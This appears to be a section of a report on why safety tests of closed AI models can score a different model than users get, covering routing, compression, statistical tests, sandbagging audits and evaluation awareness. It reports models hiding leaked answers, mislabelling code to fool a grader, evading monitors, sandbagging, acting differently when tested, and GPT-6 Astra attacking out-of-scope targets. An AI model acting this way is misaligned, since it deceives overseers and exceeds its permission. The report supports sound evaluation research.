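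Effort is still the easiest of the three controls to study on current closed models, because most offer several levels. Running the same prompts at the lowest and highest levels shows whether a result depends on the setting, although it may not show why. A score averaged across settings can't show this difference. In another test of harmful computer use, Anthropic ran 112 tasks with and without extended reasoning but published one combined refusal rate per model, 88.3 per cent for Opus 4.6. The model could have refused equally often in both modes, or refused every task in one and about three-quarters in the other.

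## Is the model tested the model that users get?

A tester can hold the system prompt, the reasoning effort and every other setting constant and still measure a different model from the one that answers users. The developer may have trained the model further since the test, or replaced it with a newer one under the same name. Another company may be running a compressed copy. A classifier may send some requests to an older model. Sometimes a tester who knows where to look can see the difference in the reply. Otherwise the tester has to infer it statistically, and some of the best methods need weights or log-probabilities that closed models often don't provide.

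### Checkpoints, names and updates

Before a release, evaluators test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. The developer may train it further before the launch, and even a little training can change behaviour that it was not aimed at. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, trained Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 1,000 examples of computer code and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the examples, their statistical test distinguished the retrained model's text from the original's more than half the time. They did not measure whether the training affected safety.

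The model behind a name can change after release. OpenAI introduced the name chat-latest on 5 May 2026 and had updated the model behind it five times by 24 November, at intervals of 23 to 62 days. A test that ran for a month could easily have covered two versions. Dated names avoid this problem where OpenAI offers them. In January 2026, OpenAI pointed the name gpt-realtime-mini to a December version, but customers could still request the October version by its date.

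Two testers can also use the same model name on the same day and reach different models. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the model behind an alias (a name that points to another model) in its security programme can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved for the customer.

Even a dated model name fixes only the weights. In February 2026 OpenAI changed its serving software so that GPT-5.2 ran about 40 per cent faster, and told customers that the weights were the same. Such a change can still alter the rounding in the model's calculations, which occasionally changes an answer.

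### Faults and compressed copies

Serving software can also have faults. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an error in how it encoded images for both models. The error had made them worse at understanding pictures, including the screenshots they rely on to operate a computer. OpenAI did not publish the share of requests affected, but it advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations. A red-teamer who hid malicious instructions in pictures while the error was present might have concluded that the models resisted the attack, when they had misread the pictures.

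There have been other cases. OpenAI fixed a smaller image fault in GPT-5.4 in March 2026, eight days after release. Until January 2026, its image model gpt-image-1.5 wrongly used high fidelity for edits even when the customer explicitly chose low.

Other companies that host a model may alter it to save money, usually by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The model then needs much less memory, but its probabilities shift slightly because each weight can take fewer values (only 16 for a 4-bit weight). In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 produced text detectably different from the output of Meta's published weights. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that would affect the output.

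Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. The test could not establish the causes, which might include quantisation, a watermark or a mistake in the sampling settings. One of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no company saw the results before publication.

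### What happens to a flagged request

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began answering some flagged requests with a less capable model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six models with classifiers that can decline a request: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. An earlier version of the page listed only Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced alongside Fable 5, does not have these classifiers, so a tester can't assume that results from one model apply to the other.

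The table combines that list with Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* and two other OpenAI pages on its safety checks.

| Model and route | What triggers the check | What happens | How the tester can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, apps | Risky cybersecurity requests | Opus 4.8 answers | Notice, and a label on the reply |
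| Claude Opus 5.5, apps | Risky biology, or work on frontier language models | Opus 5 answers | Notice, and a label on the reply |
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, apps | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Block | No answer |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, API | A classifier declines the request | Block, unless the customer has set up a fallback | Stop reason, or the name of the model that answered |
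| Claude Haiku 5.5, API | A classifier declines the request | Block; the customer's own software must retry | Stop reason |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Suspected high-risk cyber activity | GPT-5.2 answers | API request logs; notice in the command-line tool, with other apps to follow |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Risky cyber or biology requests, or many recent ones from the account | Extra check, then an answer or a block; the user may choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna | Message in Codex; API replies may take longer |
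| GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, API | Suspicious cyber activity | Error, or temporary loss of access | Error code "cyber_policy" |

Apps and APIs treat the same request differently. In Anthropic's apps, automatic switching to an older model is on unless the user turns it off, and after a switch the conversation stays with that model until the user changes it back. Anthropic's API blocks the request by default. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the news site Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI's apps would ask the user to review a flagged action, while a task sent through the API would stop.

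The host can matter too. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the institute's testing software, the software's fallback option works only on Anthropic's API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services, the software ignores the option and gives a warning. The same script could therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's API but be blocked on the other services.

A tester's earlier work can also affect later results. After many risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily check every request that the account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic considers "account trust signals" as it refines its safeguards. An account that has sent a thousand attacks may therefore be treated differently from a new customer's. Testers can check for this by sending some of the same prompts from a fresh account, if the provider's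 terms allow it.

These notices depend on the developer's cooperation, and some sources claim that switches have happened without notice. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site relying on other outlets' reports, wrote that flagged Fable 5 sessions returned worse output without any signal before 11 June 2026, and that Anthropic admitted it had made the "wrong tradeoff" in its first handling of these sessions. If so, anyone who tested Fable 5 in the first two days after its release may have unknowingly scored the degraded output. In September 2025, the self-published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (lex-au, 2025) claimed that ChatGPT was sending some GPT-5 prompts to an undocumented safety model. This is one person's analysis and weaker evidence than a developer's documentation.

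### How a tester ends up scoring the wrong model

In a hypothetical test, a tester sends 200 harmful hacking requests to Claude Fable 5 through the API, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The classifiers stop 120 of them, and Opus 4.8 complies with 30 of those. Fable 5 answers the other 80 and complies with four. The tester could easily attribute all 34 harmful responses to Fable 5, although 30 came from Opus 4.8.

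A script that ignores which model gave each answer will count 34 harmful answers to 200 requests and report an attack success rate of 17 per cent for Fable 5. Fable 5 wrote only four of the 34, so its rate is 2 per cent of all requests, or 5 per cent of the requests it answered.

The 17 per cent figure is still useful for showing what a user gets when automatic switching is on, but it doesn't measure Fable 5. In a capability test, the error usually runs in the opposite direction, because the older model answers the hardest security questions and its mistakes are counted against the newer one.

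Counting refusals doesn't solve the problem. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, once a customer sets up fallbacks, a "refusal" means that every model in the chain declined. If Opus 4.8 answered all 120 flagged requests in some form, the script would record no blocks.

Conversations with several turns are harder to score. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's API sends later turns of that conversation straight to the model that took over. The reply where the switch first happens contains a marker, but later replies don't, because no model declined those turns. In a ten-turn attack that triggers the classifier on turn three, Opus 4.8 might write every reply from then on. The tester can still identify the model from the name in each reply and from the usage record, which lists every model that ran.

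How the tester receives the reply also affects which model writes it. If the reply arrives piece by piece and the classifier interrupts it, the fallback model continues from the text already written, so one reply can contain text from two models. The model name at the start of that reply is still the one the tester requested. If the tester asks for the whole reply at once, the API discards the interrupted text and the fallback model starts again.

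The number of blocks can depend on how busy the fallback model is. When that model is overloaded or the customer has reached its request limit, the API returns the original refusal. A tester who sends requests quickly may therefore record more blocks than one who sends the same requests slowly.

### Has the refusal rate changed?

When the reply gives no sign of a change, a tester can repeat the test and compare the results. Suppose a model refused 180 of 200 harmful prompts in March (90 per cent) and 160 of 200 in June (80 per cent). Some difference would be likely even if the model had not changed, because its answers are partly random.

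The usual check divides the difference between the two rates by the size of difference that chance typically produces. Write $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ for the two rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the numbers of prompts, and $\hat p$ for the rate in both tests together:

$$z = \frac{\hat p_1 - \hat p_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is 340 out of 400, or 0.85, so

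$$z = \frac{0.90 - 0.80}{\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 \times 0.01}} \approx 2.8$$

If nothing had changed, a $z$ at least this far from zero would come up about once in 200 comparisons. By convention, testers count a $z$ above 1.96 or below -1.96 as a detected change. Chance alone produces a value that extreme about once in 20 comparisons.

With 50 prompts in each test, the same rates mean 45 refusals and then 40. For this difference of ten percentage points, $z$ is only about 1.4, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The tester can't conclude that the model changed, but can't rule it out either, because tests with 50 prompts each would detect a true fall from 90 to 80 per cent only about 29 per cent of the time. With 200 prompts in each, they would detect it about 80 per cent of the time. Detecting a fall from 90 to 88 per cent that reliably would take about 3,800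 prompts in each test.

The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. If the tester sent the same prompts both times, it is better to look only at the prompts whose result changed. Let $b$ be the number that went from refusal to compliance and $c$ the number that went the other way. Then

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

In the larger test, $b$ must exceed $c$ by 20. If 25 prompts changed one way and 5 the other, $z$ is about 3.7. Even in the least favourable case, where 40 changed one way and 20 the other, $z$ is about 2.6.

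Testers who frequently check whether a model has changed need a stricter significance threshold, because someone who runs the comparison every week at the usual 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. Testers also can't tell from a detected change alone what caused it. The developer may have updated the model, adjusted a classifier or changed a default setting.

### Comparing the text itself

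Refusal rates reduce each answer to one of two labels, which discards most of its information. Gao and colleagues instead compare the full text of the answers. In their main simulations, they used 25 prompts, each asking for a continuation of a short Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each of two sources, the service under test and a reference. The reference could be a set of published weights or an earlier sample from the same service.

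They measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions where both have the same token. For answers $y$ and $y'$, call this count $k(y,y')$. With $P$ as the reference and $Q$ as the service, the distance for one prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer agree at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9), or 8. If both sources used the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. The tester can check whether 8 is large by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating the distance each time. If the real distance exceeds 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the tester treats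 the two sources as different.

The test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across the changes that Gao and colleagues simulated, which included quantisation and watermarks. It always detected a swap between model families, but it was weak at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Auditing one service with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

A detected difference doesn't mean the model got worse. On coding problems, the distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. In several cases, their accuracy was nearly the same even though the text differed a great deal.

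*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service but requires the original weights. For each of 100 prompts, the testers generate 100 answers with a local copy of the model. They use it to score every answer, including the service's, by how high the answer's tokens rank among the model's own predictions, and record where the service's answer falls among the local ones. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so the 100 positions should spread evenly; if they bunch together, the models differ.

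This test uses ordinary prompts without repeating them, so a dishonest host would struggle to recognise an audit. Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to an altered model, and scored the test by its average detection rate over that range. A test no better than chance would score about 0.05. Theirs scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when the host had added a hidden jailbreak prompt, and between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit copies of three models. For 8-bit copies it scored between 0.05 and 0.13, little or no better than chance.

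The test by Zhu and colleagues beat the test by Gao and colleagues in most of these comparisons. But Zhu and colleagues gave each test 100 answers from the service, while Gao and colleagues had used 250, so the gap might be smaller with 250 answers.

The rank-based test was also less sensitive to trivial differences. One host left out the space at the start of every reply, which shifted the text, so the older test found a difference in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the older test found a difference in 21 per cent of trials.

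### Where the detection methods fail

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to detect a model substitution that the host is trying to hide. For one of them, they trained classifiers to recognise a model from its writing, using 10,000 answers from each version. Earlier researchers had used this method to tell different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. When the classifiers had to distinguish a model from its 8-bit copy, they were right about 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing.

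Asking the model what it was worked no better. Its answers sometimes gave the model family but seldom its size or whether it had been compressed, and a system prompt could make it give a false identity. Compression was also hard to detect from benchmark scores because they barely changed. On one standard exam, Llama-3 70B scored 78.2 per cent and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8 per cent. Checking for identical answers at temperature 0 was too strict a test. Across 100 prompts, the answers from outside services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy of the same model.

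The test by Gao and colleagues also did worse here than in its original paper. It detected 8-bit compression less than 20 per cent of the time in smaller models. It did better on larger models, unless the host mixed answers from the original and compressed versions. When one answer in five came from the compressed version, the detection rate fell to about 5 per cent, the same as the false alarm rate. Zhu and colleagues also found the test weak on 8-bit versions, so the original paper's median detection rate of 77.4 per cent is a poor guide to how well it detects light compression.

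Log-probabilities gave the strongest signal of any software method, because even a small change to the weights alters them. However, they also vary slightly with the hardware and software. To use them, the tester needs a service that returns them and a copy of the weights for comparison.

| Method | Requires | Answers from the service | Best at finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-rate comparison | An earlier test | 200 in the example | Large changes in refusals | Small changes need thousands of prompts |
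| Model equality test (Gao) | Reference answers, which can be old ones from the same service | 250 | A different model family | Light compression, mixing, formatting |
| Rank-based test (Zhu) | Open weights | 100, plus 10,000 local answers | Hidden jailbreak prompts | 8-bit copies |
| Text classifier | Thousands of labelled answers | Varies | A different model family | Cannot detect 8-bit copies |
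| Log-probability comparison | Log-probabilities and open weights | Varies | Small changes to weights | Few services return enough data |

For a closed model, this rules out the rank-based test and the usual form of the log-probability comparison. Testers without the weights could in principle compare today's log-probabilities with last month's. But Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that Anthropic's API did not return log-probabilities, and OpenAI has since withdrawn them for GPT-6 Astra.

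The equality test still works because an earlier sample can serve as the reference. An evaluator with pre-release access could save 250 answers to harmless prompts and compare them with 250 more collected after launch, for a few dollars at most. If the test finds a difference, the earlier safety results may no longer apply. If it finds none, the evaluator still has to repeat some of the harmful prompts, because harmless ones would not reveal a change in the classifiers.

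Cai and colleagues think hardware offers a better solution. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can certify which software and weights it is running. In their experiment, using one reduced the server's token output under heavy load by about 3 per cent, although users waited 16 per cent longer for the first token. For a closed model, such a certificate could show that testers and the public were using the same weights without revealing the weights, but the developer would have to offer it.

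### After a model is retired

All these comparisons need a second set of answers, which outsiders can't collect after the company shuts the model down. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its research model o3-deep-research on 23 July, about 13 months after releasing it. The shutdown included the dated version, so even testers who had recorded exactly which model they used had only those three months to collect more answers.

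Suppose one tester reports that an attack succeeded against such a model 20 per cent of the time, and another later gets 5 per cent on its successor. The developer may have fixed the weakness, the first tester may have made a mistake, or the two may have used different settings. If the old model were still available, the second tester could run the attack on it and find out. Others can use saved transcripts to check whether the first tester judged the answers correctly, but not to find out how often the model would have given those answers.

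The interface can disappear as well. OpenAI shut down its Assistants API in August 2026 and announced in June that it would also close its Evals platform, which customers used to run tests. Anyone repeating a test built on either one has to rewrite it, even if the model is still available, and rewriting it may change the result.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need to keep access to a model after newer ones replace it. This would make replication possible and make it harder for developers to publish only their most favourable runs. Anthropic's offer to let researchers apply for access to the retired Claude Opus 4 partly meets this need, though Anthropic decides who gets access.

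## What does deeper access find that queries miss?

Refusal rates and saved answers show what a model wrote, but not how close it came to writing something else, why it answered as it did, or what it could have done without its safeguards. With deeper access, testers can answer some of these questions. Developers and government testers have published striking findings from such access, but few experiments have compared different kinds of access on the same models. In the broadest comparison described here, the best tools did not use the model's internals.

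### Log-probabilities

Suppose a tester is worried about one particular reply of five tokens, such as a command that deletes a company's backups. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.1 once the earlier ones are in place, the whole reply has a probability of

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once, a tester who can only repeat the request needs

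$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.00001)} \approx 300{,}000$$

queries.

A tester with access to log-probabilities needs only one pass through the model. The tester appends the five tokens to the request, and the model scores them all at once because it computes probabilities at every position in the text it reads. Each token's log-probability is about −2.30, so the five add up to about −11.5, the natural logarithm of 1 in 100,000.

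This only works if the interface scores text that the tester wrote. If it scores only the model's own reply and a few likely alternatives, the tester would at best see the 0.1 for the first token. To see the values for the other four, the tester would also have to prefill the tokens before them.

The result also covers one wording only. The chance of a harmful reply to a request $x$ is the sum over every reply in the set $H$ of harmful ones:

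$$p(\text{harm} \mid x) = \sum_{y \in H} p(y \mid x)$$

and the tester has read a single term of that sum. If the model could write the command in a thousand ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, it would produce a harmful reply 1 per cent of the time. A tester who sampled 299 replies would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. A tester who relied on the log-probability of one wording would put the risk a thousand times too low.

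Long answers make this worse. If a model assigns each of 500 tokens a probability of 0.9, that exact text has a probability below 1 in $10^{22}$, even if the model gives some version of the same answer every time. Log-probabilities are therefore most useful where the wording hardly varies, as with a password, a command or the first few words of a refusal. Sampling is better at finding behaviour that can take many forms.

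### Raw reasoning

The raw chain of thought can show why a model gave a particular answer. In one case that Anthropic describes, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was working with a database that held the answer to its task, in records its instructions had put off limits. The model was dealing with a separate problem when it ran too broad a search by accident and saw the answer in the results. It submitted the leaked figure without mentioning the leak, and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion. The model had written in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Someone who saw only the submission would have recorded a correct answer with a sensible margin of error.

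Reading a model's reasoning can be enough to catch some problems, but to find out whether the reasoning affects what the model does, researchers have to edit it and let the model continue. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with o3 in a joint project on scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. When they removed o3's reasoning about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

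The starting rates probably differ because the edits began from different runs. Researchers can remove reasoning about being tested only where the model has written it, and would naturally insert it where the model has not. If that is what happened, o3 took covert actions about half as often when it suspected a test. Removing the suspicion raised the rate to roughly that of the runs where o3 had not suspected a test, and inserting it lowered the rate by about half of the difference between the two groups.

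Suspicious and unsuspecting runs could differ for other reasons, for example because the tasks that look most artificial also offer the least temptation. The edits are better evidence because they change the reasoning but not the task. However, a model may treat inserted text differently from its own, as Wang and colleagues found with Claude. Still, a tester limited to queries would have seen only one overall rate, with no way to tell how much suspicion had lowered it.

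Models don't always mention what they are doing in their written reasoning. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to carry out a harmful side task without alerting another model that was monitoring them. Claude Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26 per cent. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Opus 4.6 completed the side task unnoticed in 18 per cent of attempts, more often than earlier Claude models did. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar weakness in GPT-6 Astra, which could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers told it to evade monitoring.

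A model might also hide information in the wording of its reasoning, for instance by using a numbered list to mean one thing and a bulleted list another. Anthropic checked for this by training one copy of Opus 4.6's base model on the reasoning from 11,000 maths transcripts and another copy on paraphrases of that reasoning, which should have erased most hidden signals. The two copies did about equally well on a maths exam, so the wording probably carried little hidden information that the model needed there. Outsiders who can only read the reasoning can't run this check, because it requires training the model.

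### Models with reduced safeguards

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show how refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Anthropic compared versions from different points in training on about 200 tests of dangerous capabilities and found eight in which a later version did much worse than an earlier one. Three of the eight were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the later versions scored badly on them because they often refused. A version without refusal training answered the questions and scored highly. Someone who tested only the later versions could have mistaken refusals for a lack of knowledge.

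In two other weapons-related tests, scores fell even though the models rarely refused. Anthropic thinks the cause was harmless variation but did not fully explain the drop. Testing a model with reduced safeguards can therefore reveal an ability that refusals hid, but it doesn't explain every low score.

Similarly, AISI switches off developers' cyber classifiers for some hacking tests, which OpenAI says is meant to measure underlying capability. Such tests can also reveal what a model does without being asked. On 28 September 2026, AISI published results from simulations in which GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment. AISI had tested the model before its public release, with the cyber classifiers off.

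A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The first two rates would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If those were the counts, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

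The test compares models and shows the behaviour that OpenAI's standard safeguards have to contain. AISI notes that OpenAI designed those safeguards to block this behaviour. The test does not compare Astra with its classifiers on and off, so it can't show how many attacks the classifiers would have stopped.

Unclear instructions explain at most some of the attacks. AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval even though it had noted that the reply was probably automatic, something only a tester with access to its raw reasoning could have known.

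AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently as a result. A model might be more careful if it suspected a test, or less restrained if it believed its victims were imaginary.

AISI's newest result of this kind, published on 1 December 2026, concerns only capability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the most protected part of a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens. Classifiers would have many chances to interrupt a run that long, so a tester using the public product would have struggled to measure this ability.

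Other features of the test made the attack easier. The network had no human defenders, one of Windows' built-in protections was off, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI had intended. The finding applies to attackers who have got past the safeguards and are targeting networks like this one.

### Fine-tuning

A model can also sandbag, or underperform on purpose, without refusing anything. Switching off classifiers doesn't help with this, and the wrong answers may look like honest mistakes. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether a team of auditors could detect sandbagging.

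A red team prepared five open-weight models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to do worse on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd behaviors to make them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger.

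A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by sending queries and examining activations. In a further 80 person-hours, it could also fine-tune the models. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging, and at most 50 per cent confident that each harmless model was. It also had to give intelligible evidence. The table shows its overall confidence that each model was sandbagging.

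| Model | What it was | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one of the five models correctly before fine-tuning and two afterwards. Coin flips would have averaged two and a half. The team may have exaggerated its confidence to meet the winning thresholds, but it had also written that Cedar was the only model it would deploy.

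In the first phase, the blue team relied mainly on transcripts and prompts, and found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model's next-token probabilities as well as its words, so it made the kinds of mistakes that an honest weak model makes. Because of this training, log-probabilities might not have exposed Cedar either.

The team also tried various system prompts, expecting a sandbagger's scores to jump under some of them. But Cedar improved less than some harmless models, and even irrelevant prompts raised harmless models' scores. An automated reviewer treated Baobab's 49.9 per cent on a science exam as suspiciously close to half. The team suspected Yew partly because they expected it to outperform the small model it copied.

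Fine-tuning showed that Cedar was sandbagging. After the team trained it on a single correct solution from a stronger model, its scores rose sharply across several tests. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges, and wrongly became less confident that Oak was sandbagging. In a later analysis, when it was already known which models were sandbagging, training Oak on one example raised its score on those challenges by 35 percentage points.

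But fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. Giving Oak its password raised its score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain may have been ability that Oak had not been hiding. The harmless Baobab gained 10 points on the science exam after training on one example. Many models learned to win at noughts and crosses almost every time, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

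Taylor and colleagues therefore think that fine-tuning is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. This may be enough for a tester who wants to know what a model could do, but it doesn't prove that the model was hiding something. The method also depends on choosing the right examples. Training on tasks where Oak did not sandbag failed to reveal its hidden ability, and training the models not to refuse did not improve either sandbagger's performance. Real sandbagging might also be harder to remove than a password lock.

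The blue team had the weights throughout, so the game shows what permission to train added for one team and five models. It does not compare testers who have only queries with testers who have full access. The score might have been higher if the team had used the extra hours differently.

### Reading activations

Activations offer a way to check for things that a model represents internally but doesn't write. The sandbagging team used a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a list of activations $h$ by a learned weight and adds up the results:

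$$\text{score} = w \cdot h = \sum_i w_i h_i$$

To learn the weights $w$, the team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, followed this with a true or false statement, and recorded its activations. The probe learned to give higher scores to the dishonest cases.

Cedar's probe scores were high across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. The probes had picked out the sandbagger that the team thought most trustworthy. But the team didn't rely on them, partly because it wasn't sure what they measured. Double negatives also triggered the probes, which made the harmless Baobab look deceptive. The probes didn't work at all on Oak, and the team rightly ignored them after they failed its checks. Deeper access had produced the right evidence about Cedar, but the auditors had no good way to tell it from the false alarms.

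Anthropic used activations to look for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. In its automated audits, another AI model put Mythos Preview into scenarios that might tempt it to misbehave. Anthropic then applied an activation verbaliser, a tool that turns activations into a short text description, to the token just before each of Mythos Preview's replies. A separate model checked whether the description mentioned a test. Anthropic had already removed conversations in which the scenario mentioned evaluation.

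The model showed no sign of awareness in 83.0 per cent of its turns, unclear signs in 9.4 per cent, and awareness in the other 7.6 per cent. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report, breaks down the last group:

| Where the awareness appeared | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Activations only | 6.5% |
| Written text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Apollo Research compares the 6.5 per cent with the 0.8 per cent. Written awareness totals 1.1 per cent when the turns where both appeared are included. Someone who read everything the model wrote would have found about one in seven of the turns that showed awareness.

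By the same figures, the verbaliser detected nothing in most of the turns where the model openly wrote about being in a test. One possible reason is that Anthropic applied it only at the start of each reply, and the model may have become suspicious later. The true rate of unspoken awareness could therefore be higher than 6.5 per cent.

False alarms, on the other hand, could inflate the verbaliser's count. To check for this, Anthropic ran the verbaliser on about 2,700 turns from 465 of its staff's coding sessions, and it flagged seven turns, or roughly 0.3 per cent. That is reassuring, but the sessions were mostly ordinary work, and Anthropic acknowledges that dramatic situations might set off more false alarms even when they are real. A second method, a probe for evaluation awareness, agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

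The two methods agreed in some cases, but not in one scenario that cast the model as a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace. When a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium, the model refused and reasoned about nuclear proliferation as if the danger were real, while the verbaliser described the model's activations in terms of a safety evaluation. A tester who saw only the raw reasoning would have had no reason to think that the model suspected a test.

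Activations can also suggest a motive for something already visible in the output. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, which are small automated programs. It used them anyway and added an unused variable named "No_macro_used", set to "True", at the top of its code. Anyone reading the code could have noticed the false label. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the label was meant to fool an automated grader, a motive that did not appear in the model's reasoning. Anthropic did not test whether this internal state caused the behaviour.

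Later results also point to unspoken awareness. Apollo Research reports that a newer Anthropic method for describing activations in words found signs of it 16 per cent of the time, but the change in method means this does not establish an increase since Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls the rates for its later model Mythos 5 significant and says the model did not always state its awareness.

### Does the awareness change behaviour?

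Awareness undermines a test only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic found no obvious difference between Mythos Preview's alignment scores in the scenarios that aroused the most unspoken awareness and its scores in the others. It also tried suppressing the awareness, a technique called steering. Researchers record a model's activations on pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they describe a test, and subtract one average from the other:

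$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{test}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no test}}$$

While the model works, they then subtract a small multiple of the scaled result from its activations:

$$h' = h - 0.1\,v$$

Anthropic chose a steering strength of 0.1 because stronger steering produced too many garbled answers. It also steered with unrelated differences, such as that between a train arriving and one leaving, to check that tampering with the activations did not by itself change behaviour.

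Steering led to a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour in an early version of Mythos Preview, mostly help with harmful requests. The average deception score rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

Anthropic had found a similar pattern in Opus 4.6. One of the four differences it tried moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the audits, and the others had much smaller effects. In three further tests that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research, misconduct stayed near zero in every condition. Steering did not significantly change the model's scores on a biology test, so Anthropic found no sign that the model had been hiding knowledge there.

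These null results suggest that some good results do not depend on the model recognising a test. But steering did not remove that awareness completely. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 almost stopped mentioning that it was being tested, while an activation oracle, another tool that describes activations in words, still detected fairly high rates of unspoken awareness.

That measurement may have been too sensitive. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the description of any one of them mentioned a test. If the tool wrongly flagged 2 per cent of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag

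$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

of transcripts with no awareness at all. The actual error rate may be much lower, but an any-of-50 rule can turn a small one into a large overstatement.

The increases may show how the model would behave if it believed a harmful request was real. But Anthropic points out that thinking about tests may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing those thoughts makes the model worse at noticing harmful requests, and the increases are weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

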